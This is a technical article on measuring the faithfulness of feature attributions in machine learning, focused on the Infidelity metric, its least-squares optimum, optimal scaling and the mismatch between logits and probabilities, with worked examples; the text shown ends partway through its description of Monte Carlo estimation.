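# Measuring the fidelity of local feature attributions: Infidelity, Prediction Change and the cost of Monte Carlo estimation

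## What it means for an attribution to be faithful to a model

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each feature of the input, such as an income figure in a credit application, a word in a text or a pixel in a photograph. People usually take a positive number to mean that the feature is evidence for the outcome, a negative number to mean that it is evidence against the outcome, and the size of the number to show how strong the evidence is. Deep neural networks have too many interacting parts for anyone to read the reasons for a prediction directly from the model, so people who need those reasons, in medicine and finance for instance, often rely on attributions.

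Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing feature attributions, and these methods often give different results for the same prediction. Fidelity metrics check an attribution against the model by changing the input and comparing the change in the model's output with what the attribution implies. Two such metrics, Infidelity and Prediction Change, test different claims and require very different amounts of computation.

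### Scores and attributions

A classifier computes one output per class, so an explanation has to specify which output it concerns. The score $s(x)$ is the model's value for that output at the input $x$. It may be the probability of the class or the logit, the raw number from which the network computes the probability. The two can move differently, because the probability of one class also rises when the logits of the others fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the logit when they searched for images that a network would rate highly for a given class. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025), which compares fidelity metrics, follows the common practice of computing attributions from logits and evaluating them on probabilities.

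For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the attribution is a vector $a(x) = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$. It depends on the model, the input, the attribution method and the method's settings.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

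Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge fidelity by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help users do a task doesn't measure fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

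*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heatmaps for image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputing the heatmaps at each stage. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that lets only positive signals pass backwards through the network, did not change even when all the learned weights were gone. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to zero almost at once. Someone looking at the pictures would have missed that change. A method can pass this test and still describe the model badly.

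Judging by eye can also favor the wrong method. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares two heatmaps for a handwritten zero. One gives weight to the empty middle of the digit, which looks like a sensible clue, and the other is more scattered. When pixels were blanked out in the order each map ranked them, the scattered map's ranking changed the score more until about 20 pixels had been removed, and the other map's ranking changed it more after that.

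Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measurement of fidelity is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods for language models, reports that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that fidelity is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and necessarily loses something. Attributions allow a narrower test than one of the model's reasoning as a whole. Their values imply how the score will respond when the input changes, and a tester can check this without inspecting the model's internals.

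### Five ways to compute an attribution

The gradient $\nabla s(x)$ is the simplest attribution for a differentiable model. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes at the input $x$ when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with the linear model, whose gradient is its weights, and treat the gradient of other models as the weights of a linear approximation near $x$. In a network, one backward pass computes all the entries.

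Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the score with respect to that feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product, $x_i \, \partial s / \partial x_i$, as a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the feature were set to zero.

That estimate fails where the score has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At the input 2 the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input are zero, although the score differs from its value at 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the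 straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has traveled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the score. In general, the entries of Integrated Gradients add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property called completeness.

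Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, treats the features as the players. The value of feature $i$ is a weighted average, over all subsets of the other features, of how much the score changes when feature $i$ joins the subset. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so practical versions approximate this average. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness, but the two methods can give different attributions. For the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 all the credit while Shapley values split it equally. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

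LIME needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of the input, score each with the model, and fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The user chooses how to alter the input, how many copies to draw, how fast the weight falls with distance and how strongly to penalize complicated fits. These choices can spoil the result. For example, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that the linear model may degenerate when the weighting is too narrow.

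Experiments on fidelity also use SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over those copies.

### Local and baseline-oriented attributions

These methods do not all estimate the same quantity. A local attribution, such as the gradient, describes how the score responds to small changes in each feature around the input. A baseline-oriented attribution, such as Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, divides the difference between the scores at the input and at a baseline among the features. Gradient times input is also baseline-oriented, with zero as its baseline, although its entries add up exactly to that difference only in special cases, such as a linear score without a constant term.

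Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes and choose the second. But if the investor has already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000, so ranking them by contribution reverses the order.

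The terms "local" and "global" have two meanings in this field. Ancona and colleagues use them for the two kinds of attribution, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Infidelity, adopts their terms and advises comparing the two kinds separately. Elsewhere, a "local" explanation is any explanation of a single prediction, and a "global" one describes the model as a whole. Lundberg and Lee use "local" in that sense for methods that include SHAP, which would be global in Ancona and colleagues' scheme. Iselborn and colleagues introduced the term "baseline-oriented" to avoid the confusion.

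A score with three features makes the distinction exact. Let

$$s(z) = 3z_1 + z_2 - 2z_3, \qquad x = (-1, 2, 1),$$

with the baseline at zero. Then $s(x) = -3 + 2 - 2 = -3$, and the score at the baseline is 0.

| Feature | Value in $x$ | Gradient | Gradient times input | Score with this feature at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −5 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The gradient (3, 1, −2) gives the exact effect of small changes. Raising feature 1 from −1 to −0.9 raises the score by 0.3, as the slope of 3 implies. Gradient times input, (−3, 2, −2), gives the exact comparison with the baseline. Moving feature 1 from −1 to 0 raises the score from −3 to 0, so the feature's current value lowers the score by 3, and the three entries add up to −3, the full difference between $s(x)$ and $s(0)$. The two vectors give feature 1 opposite signs, and it ranks highest in one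 and lowest in the other, but both are correct because they measure different things.

More elaborate baseline-oriented methods would also produce the second vector. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so Integrated Gradients also gives $w_i x_i$, the weight times the value. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values for a linear model with independent features are $w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, which is again (−3, 2, −2) if every feature has mean zero.

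LIME can give either kind of attribution, depending on how it alters the copies of the input. If it adds small noise to the feature values and the fit has no penalty, the linear model recovers the slopes (3, 1, −2). If it instead switches whole features on or off, with "off" meaning zero, the score becomes a linear function of the switches with coefficients (−3, 2, −2), and LIME recovers those. Ribeiro and colleagues use such switches for words and for patches of an image, which they gray out. Iselborn and colleagues class LIME as local throughout, which fits the first procedure better than the second.

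### Two families of test

One family of fidelity tests changes the input at random and compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the actual change. The best-known of these tests is Infidelity, which averages the squared gap between the two. In the example, suppose a random change raises feature 1 by 0.1 and lowers feature 2 by 0.1. The gradient predicts a change of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the score rises from −3 to −2.8, as predicted. The baseline-oriented attribution (−3, 2, −2) is also correct, but a tester who treated its values as slopes would predict a change of −0.5 and mark it as a failure. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several related tests that change fixed-size subsets of features or replace the squared gap with a correlation.

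The other family of tests removes features in the order the attribution ranks them, usually by setting them to a baseline value, and measures how fast the score falls. Prediction Change is one of these tests. Iselborn and colleagues call the random tests unguided and the ranking-based tests guided. A guided test needs one model evaluation per removal step and no random draws, but it doesn't use the size of the attribution values. Multiplying an attribution by ten makes the predicted changes in a random test ten times too large, but it doesn't affect a test that uses only the ranking.

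Both families share a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues raised early. An unexpected score after a change to the input may result from a bad attribution, a flawed model or an altered input unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish these causes, so they derived their method from axioms.

### Choosing among hundreds of candidates

Practitioners encounter this problem when explanations disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewee would trust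 the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second. However, two attributions can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct, as happens with feature 1 in the example. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favorite method, or gave no way to settle the conflict. The samples are small, but they show that people who use these tools professionally lack an agreed procedure for resolving such conflicts.

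Some of these conflicts can't be resolved in favor of one method. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind the methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each makes its own assumptions about what a missing feature means or which changes count as nearby. Once the user has decided which question the attribution should answer, a metric can still help them choose among the many candidates for that question.

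A single attribution method can produce hundreds of candidate explanations for the same input. For tabular data, Iselborn and colleagues ran LIME with nine penalty strengths, nine widths for the distance weighting, three spreads for the altered copies and three sample sizes, which makes 729 configurations. For images, where the user must also choose how to divide the picture into patches and what to put in place of a missing patch, they ran 1,536. Across all methods, two datasets and four models, they ran 4,744. Choosing among configurations requires computing the metric once for every configuration and every input in the comparison, so a metric that is fast enough for one explanation can be too slow for the choice that practitioners have to make.

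## Infidelity: comparing predicted with actual score changes

To compute Infidelity, a tester draws a random perturbation, which is a vector $I$ with one entry per feature, subtracts it from the input and runs the model on $x - I$. Yeh and colleagues define the Infidelity of an attribution $a$ as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a, s, x) = \mathrm{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I^\top a - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

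The product $I^\top a = \sum_i I_i a_i$ is the drop in score that the attribution predicts if its entries are slopes. The difference in square brackets, written $\Delta$ below, is the actual drop. Squaring the gap between them keeps positive and negative errors from canceling and gives large errors extra weight. The expected value $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the distribution $\mu$ of the perturbations, usually estimated by random sampling. Lower values are better, and zero means the attribution predicts every change correctly.

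The tester chooses $\mu$, so it is part of the metric. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break Infidelity down into three such choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the judgments. Tests that differ in these choices can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that Infidelity can rank two explanations of the same prediction in the opposite order from a test of whether the highlighted features are enough to preserve the prediction.

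In the earlier example with the score $s(z) = 3z_1 + z_2 - 2z_3$ at $x = (-1, 2, 1)$, a random change raised feature 1 by 0.1 and lowered feature 2 by 0.1. The tester subtracts $I$, so $I = (-0.1, 0.1, 0)$ and $\Delta = -0.2$. The gradient, (3, 1, −2), has a gap of zero. Gradient times input, (−3, 2, −2), predicts a drop of 0.5 instead of the actual rise of 0.2, which adds a squared gap of 0.49 to its average.

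No sampling is necessary when the score is linear. If the weights are $g$, then $\Delta = g^\top I$ and the gap is $I^\top(a - g)$. For independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature, the average squared gap is $\sigma^2 \lVert a - g \rVert^2$. The gradient equals $g$, so its infidelity is exactly 0. Gradient times input differs from $g$ by (−6, 1, 0), whose squared length is 37, so with $\sigma = 0.2$ its infidelity is 37 × 0.04 = 1.48.

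### How Infidelity generalizes completeness and Sensitivity-n

Completeness is the special case in which the perturbation is not random at all. If $I$ is always $x - x'$, the whole step from the baseline to the input, Infidelity becomes

$$\Big(\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,a_i - [\,s(x) - s(x')\,]\Big)^2 .$$

This is zero exactly when the products $(x_i - x'_i)\,a_i$ add up to the full difference in score. This requirement is weak because one equation can't determine $d$ numbers. In the example with a zero baseline, the attribution (3, 0, 0) passes because −1 × 3 = −3, even though it ignores two features that affect the score. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that completeness over the whole input is not enough to make an explanation faithful.

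Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, requires that for every subset of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the change in score when those features are removed. With $n = d$ this is completeness, and with $n = 1$ it tests each feature separately. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that no attribution method satisfies the condition exactly for all $n$. Testers therefore measure how close a method comes by removing random subsets (100 in Gevaert and colleagues' experiments) and computing the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the score changes.

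Infidelity can use the same random subsets as one choice of $I$, but it replaces the correlation with the squared difference between predicted and actual score changes, which makes the test stricter. Pearson correlation doesn't change if every attribution is ten times too large. Because all subsets have the same size, it also doesn't change if 5 is added to every attribution. Both errors raise Infidelity. Yeh and colleagues wanted to allow perturbations other than replacing features with one fixed baseline, and they found squared error easier to optimize.

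The formula treats attributions as slopes, so it needs an adjustment for baseline-oriented attributions, which already include the distance from the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, a paper on an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, describe the adjustment. The tester multiplies the attribution by a binary vector $z$ instead of by $I$, where $z_i = 1$ if the perturbation removes feature $i$:

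$$\mathrm{E}_z\Big[\big(z^\top a - [\,s(x) - s(x - z \odot (x - x'))\,]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the example, suppose the tester sets one randomly chosen feature to zero each time. Gradient times input now scores 0, and the gradient scores 37/3, or about 12.3. The ranking is the reverse of the one under Gaussian noise. Captum leaves it to the user to declare which kind of attribution is under test, and a wrong declaration produces a poor score for a correct attribution.

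### The attribution with the lowest Infidelity

Because the gap is linear in $a$ and then squared, finding the best attribution is a least-squares problem. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = a^\top M a - 2\,a^\top b + \mathrm{E}[\Delta^2], \qquad M = \mathrm{E}[I I^\top], \quad b = \mathrm{E}[I \Delta].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $M a^* = b$, so if $M$ is invertible, the optimum is

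$$a^* = M^{-1} b .$$

These are the coefficients of a linear regression of the score changes on the perturbations, without an intercept. LIME also fits a linear model to the scores of altered inputs, so a LIME variant with the same perturbations, equal weights, no intercept and no penalty would converge to $a^*$.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so the average gradient on the line from $x - I$ to $x$, multiplied by $I$, equals $\Delta$. Yeh and colleagues substitute this into $b$, which turns the optimum $a^*$ into an average of such gradients weighted by the matrix $I I^\top$. They compare the result to SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients.

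With Gaussian noise on all features, $M$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and integration by parts gives $b = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{E}[\nabla s(x - I)]$. The optimum is therefore exactly the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad computes when it uses the same noise.

A function from Yeh and colleagues' appendix shows why averaging gradients can help. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from one strip of the surface to the next. At the point (20, 11.9), the value is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that $b$ doesn't matter. Yet raising $b$ by 4, to 15.9, raises the value to 18. The gradient averaged over a wide area is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

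The least-squares form also separates what the attribution can influence from what it can't:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = \mathrm{INFD}(a^*) + (a - a^*)^\top M\,(a - a^*).$$

Every attribution of the same prediction shares the first term. Only the second, a weighted squared distance from the optimum, depends on the attribution.

### Which perturbations favor which methods

Yeh and colleagues show that several established methods are optimal for particular perturbations. The following table adds the Gaussian case and applies each method to the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the example where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ.

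| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest Infidelity | Result for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient | (1, 0) |
| Gaussian noise on all features, $\sigma = 0.2$ | SmoothGrad with the same noise | (1, 0), after rounding |
| Setting one feature at a time to the baseline | Occlusion, the drop in score when that feature alone is removed | (1, 1) |
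| Setting random subsets to the baseline, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Setting all features to the baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |

The entries in the last three rows are baseline-oriented. The Shapley weights give a set of removed features $z$ with $|z|$ members a probability proportional to

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)} .$$

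This favors very small and very large subsets. The full set has infinite weight, which in effect forces the attributions to add up to the whole score difference. In the example, removing either feature alone lowers the score by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. Each attribution should therefore be 1, but the two must add up to 1, so the best compromise is 0.5 each. Even this optimal attribution is off by 0.5 when it predicts the effect of removing either feature alone.

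Judging by the table, the choice of perturbation favors a particular method. If two methods optimize different versions of Infidelity, comparing them under one version mostly shows which method optimizes that version. Yeh and colleagues confirmed this in one case. When they perturbed images with the Shapley weights, SHAP had the lowest Infidelity of the methods they tested.

Yeh and colleagues also proposed two new perturbations. The noisy baseline sets $I = x - (x' + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, so the altered input is the baseline plus noise. An attribution that does well on this test satisfies a version of completeness that allows for small errors in the baseline. They use the test for local attributions, but it runs the model near the baseline rather than the input. In the linear example with a zero baseline and $\sigma = 0.2$, the gradient still scores 0, while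 gradient times input scores 65.48 instead of 1.48, because almost all of the gap comes from the long step to the baseline.

Other experiments on local attributions add the noise to the input itself. Iselborn and colleagues add noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ to a subset of the features and say this follows Yeh and colleagues' approach. Both procedures use Gaussian noise and are called Infidelity, but they evaluate the model at different inputs.

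The other new perturbation, square removal, deletes a square patch at a random position in an image. Yeh and colleagues use patches because deleting scattered pixels removes little information that the surrounding pixels don't also contain, and because large images have too many subsets of pixels to cover. The squares were 1 to 10 pixels wide for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are 28 pixels wide, and 10 to 30 pixels wide for ImageNet photographs.

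The digits have a black background, which the model receives as zero. Removing a pixel that is already zero changes nothing, so the corresponding rows of $M$ are zero and $M$ has no inverse. The binary form avoids this problem by replacing $I I^\top$ with $z z^\top$, which records that a pixel was removed whatever its value.

### The floor that all attributions share

How large the shared term is depends on how far the score departs from a straight line. Suppose that around $x$ the score is exactly quadratic, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

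$$\Delta = g^\top I - \tfrac12 I^\top H I, \qquad I^\top a - \Delta = I^\top (a - g) + \tfrac12 I^\top H I .$$

With Gaussian noise on all features, the square of this gap has three parts. The squared linear part averages $\sigma^2 \lVert a - g \rVert^2$. The cross term contains products of three noise values, which average to zero because the noise is symmetric. The squared quadratic part follows from the fourth moments of the Gaussian distribution. Together they give

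$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = \sigma^2 \lVert a - g \rVert^2 + \tfrac14 \sigma^4 \big(2\,\mathrm{tr}(H^2) + (\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The gradient is the best attribution, but it no longer scores zero. The last term is a floor, because no vector of slopes can describe curvature.

For example, adding $2.5\,\lVert z - x \rVert^2$ to the three-feature score leaves the score and gradient at $x$ unchanged and makes $H$ five times the identity matrix. Then $\mathrm{tr}(H^2) = 75$ and $(\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2 = 225$, so the floor at $\sigma = 0.2$ is 0.15. The infidelity is 0.15 for the gradient and 1.63 for gradient times input. The difference is still 1.48, but the ratio has fallen from infinite to about 11. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.4 multiplies the difference by 4 and the floor by 16, so the infidelities become 2.40 and 8.32.

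The floor can also grow quickly with the number of features. If every diagonal entry of $H$ is $h$ and the rest are zero, the floor equals $\tfrac14 \sigma^4 h^2 (d^2 + 2d)$. If the typical error per feature stays the same, the distance $\lVert a - g \rVert^2$ grows only in proportion to $d$. With thousands of pixels, good and bad attributions could then receive almost the same score. This example only shows what can happen, since real networks may not have such uniform curvature.

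ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so networks built from them have piecewise linear logits, with kinks where the pieces meet. The Hessian of these logits is zero almost everywhere, so the quadratic formula doesn't describe them. Infidelity still has a floor whenever the perturbations cross kinks, because the general decomposition holds for any model.

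### Optimal scaling

The plain formula punishes an attribution for having the wrong overall size. Some methods produce values whose size means little. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards part of the gradient. To compare such methods fairly, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each attribution by the constant that minimizes its Infidelity before scoring it. Their paper mentions this "optimal scaling" only in an appendix, without a formula. Gevaert and colleagues include the constant in their definition of the metric:

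$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{E}[p\,\Delta]}{\mathrm{E}[p^2]}, \qquad p = I^\top a .$$

Here $p$ is the predicted change. The formula comes from minimizing $\mathrm{E}[(\beta p - \Delta)^2]$ over $\beta$, which is a regression with a single coefficient. Substituting the best $\beta$ back in gives the scaled metric:

$$\mathrm{INFD}_{\text{scaled}}(a) = \mathrm{E}[\Delta^2] - \frac{\mathrm{E}[p\,\Delta]^2}{\mathrm{E}[p^2]} = \mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]\,(1 - \rho^2), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{E}[p\,\Delta]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[p^2]\,\mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]}} .$$

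The quantity $\rho$ is an uncentered correlation, meaning one computed without first subtracting the averages. The factor $\mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]$ depends on the model, the input and the perturbations but not on the attribution. Scaled Infidelity therefore ranks attributions of the same prediction by $\rho^2$ alone. This makes the metric similar to the correlation it was meant to replace, except that squaring $\rho$ discards its sign.

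The linear example with $\sigma = 0.2$ shows the effects.

| Attribution | Infidelity without scaling | $\beta$ | Infidelity with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (3, 1, −2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten times the gradient (30, 10, −20) | 45.36 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Negative of the gradient (−3, −1, 2) | 2.24 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input (−3, 2, −2) | 1.48 | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| All zeros | 0.56 | undefined | 0.56 |

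Scaling gives a perfect score to the attribution that is ten times too large, as Yeh and colleagues intended. However, it also gives a perfect score to the negative of the gradient, which gets the direction of every effect wrong. In a credit application, an explanation that presented each reason for denial as a reason for approval would score as well as the correct one. The problem arises only when all the signs are flipped together. Reversing feature 1 alone, to (−3, 1, −2), gives a scaled score of 0.51, close to the worst possible. A tester could fix the problem by requiring $\beta \geq 0$. The reversed gradient would then score 0.56, the same as an attribution of all zeros.

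An attribution of all zeros predicts no change, so its Infidelity is $\mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]$ with or without scaling. With scaling, this is the worst possible score, since $1 - \rho^2$ can't exceed 1. Without scaling, it can be a fairly good score, and in the example it is better than that of gradient times input. Scaling enlarges attributions that are close to zero but not exactly zero, so a tiny attribution that points in the right direction scores well, while one that has shrunk to rounding noise scores about as badly as all zeros.

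Published Infidelity values may or may not include this step. Captum offers scaling as an option that is off by default. InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, always applies it, and its code cites Yeh and colleagues' code as the reason. The documentation for Quantus, a library of explanation metrics, lists no such option, although Quantus can divide attributions by their maximum, which is a different operation. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of Integrated Gradients, gives the formula without scaling and uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two papers can therefore rank the same attributions differently even if both report "Infidelity".

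### When attributions explain logits and the test uses probabilities

Scaling matters most when the attribution and the test use different scores. Suppose the three-feature formula gives the logit of a binary classifier. At $x$ the logit is −3, so the probability $q$ is about 0.047. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $q(1 - q)$, or about 0.045. The gradient of the logit is (3, 1, −2), and each entry is about 22 times the corresponding slope of the probability.

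Without scaling, Infidelity mostly gives better scores to attributions with small values in this example. Measured on the probability with noise of standard deviation 0.02, this correct explanation of the logit has an Infidelity of about 0.0051. An all-zero attribution scores about 0.000011, which is more than 400 times better. The attribution (−0.03, −0.01, 0.02), which has every sign wrong, scores about 0.000017.

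The problem occurs at any probability, including ones higher than in the example. Since $q(1 - q)$ is never more than 1/4, the gradient of such a logit is at least four times too large. For small perturbations, the gradient's unscaled Infidelity is therefore at least nine times that of an all-zero attribution.

Scaling corrects the mismatch in this case. With $\beta$ close to 0.045, the logit's gradient scores less than 0.0000001. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the probability, which scaling cannot remove. Scaling gives the wrong-signed attribution the same score, because it is a negative multiple of the gradient.

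With more than two classes, scaling only partly fixes the problem. A feature that raises all the logits equally has a positive slope for each logit but no effect on any probability, and multiplying the attribution by a single constant can't correct that feature's entry without changing the others. Using the same score for the attribution and the test avoids this. Gevaert and colleagues test on logits, and so does InterpretDL, again following Yeh and colleagues' code, while Quantus lets the user choose.

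Iselborn and colleagues' experiments have this mismatch and use Captum's implementation, so their Infidelity values depend heavily on whether they turned scaling on. One of their results suggests that they did. Some LIME configurations had such a strong penalty that all the attributions were close to zero, and these configurations ranked last on Infidelity. Without scaling, near-zero attributions should have scored better than accurate attributions of the logit.

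An older result may have a similar cause. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) describes a test with Gaussian noise on 100 documents. Two of the models tested were simple enough for their exact explanations to be known. For a logistic regression, the exact explanation's Infidelity was between those of LIME and SHAP. For an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, it was slightly worse than both. The researchers called this counterintuitive and didn't identify a cause. Such a result could come from a mismatch between logits and probabilities, or from treating contributions, which include the feature's value, as slopes.

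### The first published results

Yeh and colleagues (2019) ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, averaging over 50 images per dataset and applying optimal scaling. The first column of numbers in the table is for local attributions under the noisy baseline, and the other columns are for attributions multiplied by the input, under square removal.

| Method | MNIST, local | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
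|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.52 | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Attribution optimized for the test | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

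The method in the last row has the lowest Infidelity by construction, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, because it minimizes that measure. Smoothing lowered the Infidelity of every other method or left it unchanged. It helped most for local attributions on MNIST, where the test moves far from the input and the gradient at a single point predicts the score change poorly. As Yeh and colleagues smoothed over a wider area, Infidelity first fell and then gradually rose.

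The values in different columns are not comparable. Infidelity is in squared units of the score, and with scaling, each value contains the factor $\mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]$, which differs between models and perturbations. In the gradient's row, the ImageNet values are about 60 times smaller than those for CIFAR-10, but this doesn't mean the gradient explains the ImageNet model better.

The same caution applies to an experiment with a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input that cause errors. All eight attributions had much lower Infidelity on this network than on an ordinary one. The gradient's fell from 2.42 to 0.36 and SHAP's from 1.20 to 0.14. Yeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother gradients. But Infidelity would also fall if the network's score changed less under the same perturbations, even if $\rho$ stayed the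 same. Dividing each value by $\mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]$ would separate the two explanations, because only $1 - \rho^2$ would remain.

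## Why Infidelity is estimated by sampling, and how large the error is

Infidelity has an exact formula for linear and quadratic scores under Gaussian noise, but not for a neural network. In the expansion $a^\top M a - 2a^\top b + \mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]$, $M$ depends only on the perturbations, so the tester knows it in advance. But $b$ and $\mathrm{E}[\Delta^2]$ are averages that depend on the network's output at all the altered inputs.

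Evaluating the network on a regular grid of perturbations is infeasible for all but the smallest inputs. Iselborn and colleagues use HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loan records with 20 features after cleaning. A grid with only two values per feature would have about a million points. A color image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 input values.

Listing every perturbation works only when $\mu$ allows few of them. For example, setting one feature at a time to its baseline takes $d$ model runs. For images, InterpretDL also avoids random draws by moving gray squares 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide across the image in steps of 8 pixels. This makes 1,235 altered copies of a 224-pixel square image, while steps of one pixel would make 72,579. Gaussian noise allows infinitely many perturbations, so testers use Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces the expected value with the average over a random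 sample.

### The estimator

To estimate the Infidelity of one attribution at one input, a tester takes four steps:

1. Draw $K$ independent perturbations $I_1, \dots, I_K$ from $\mu$.
2. Run the model once on $x$ and once on each $x - I_k$, and record the drops in score $\Delta_k$.
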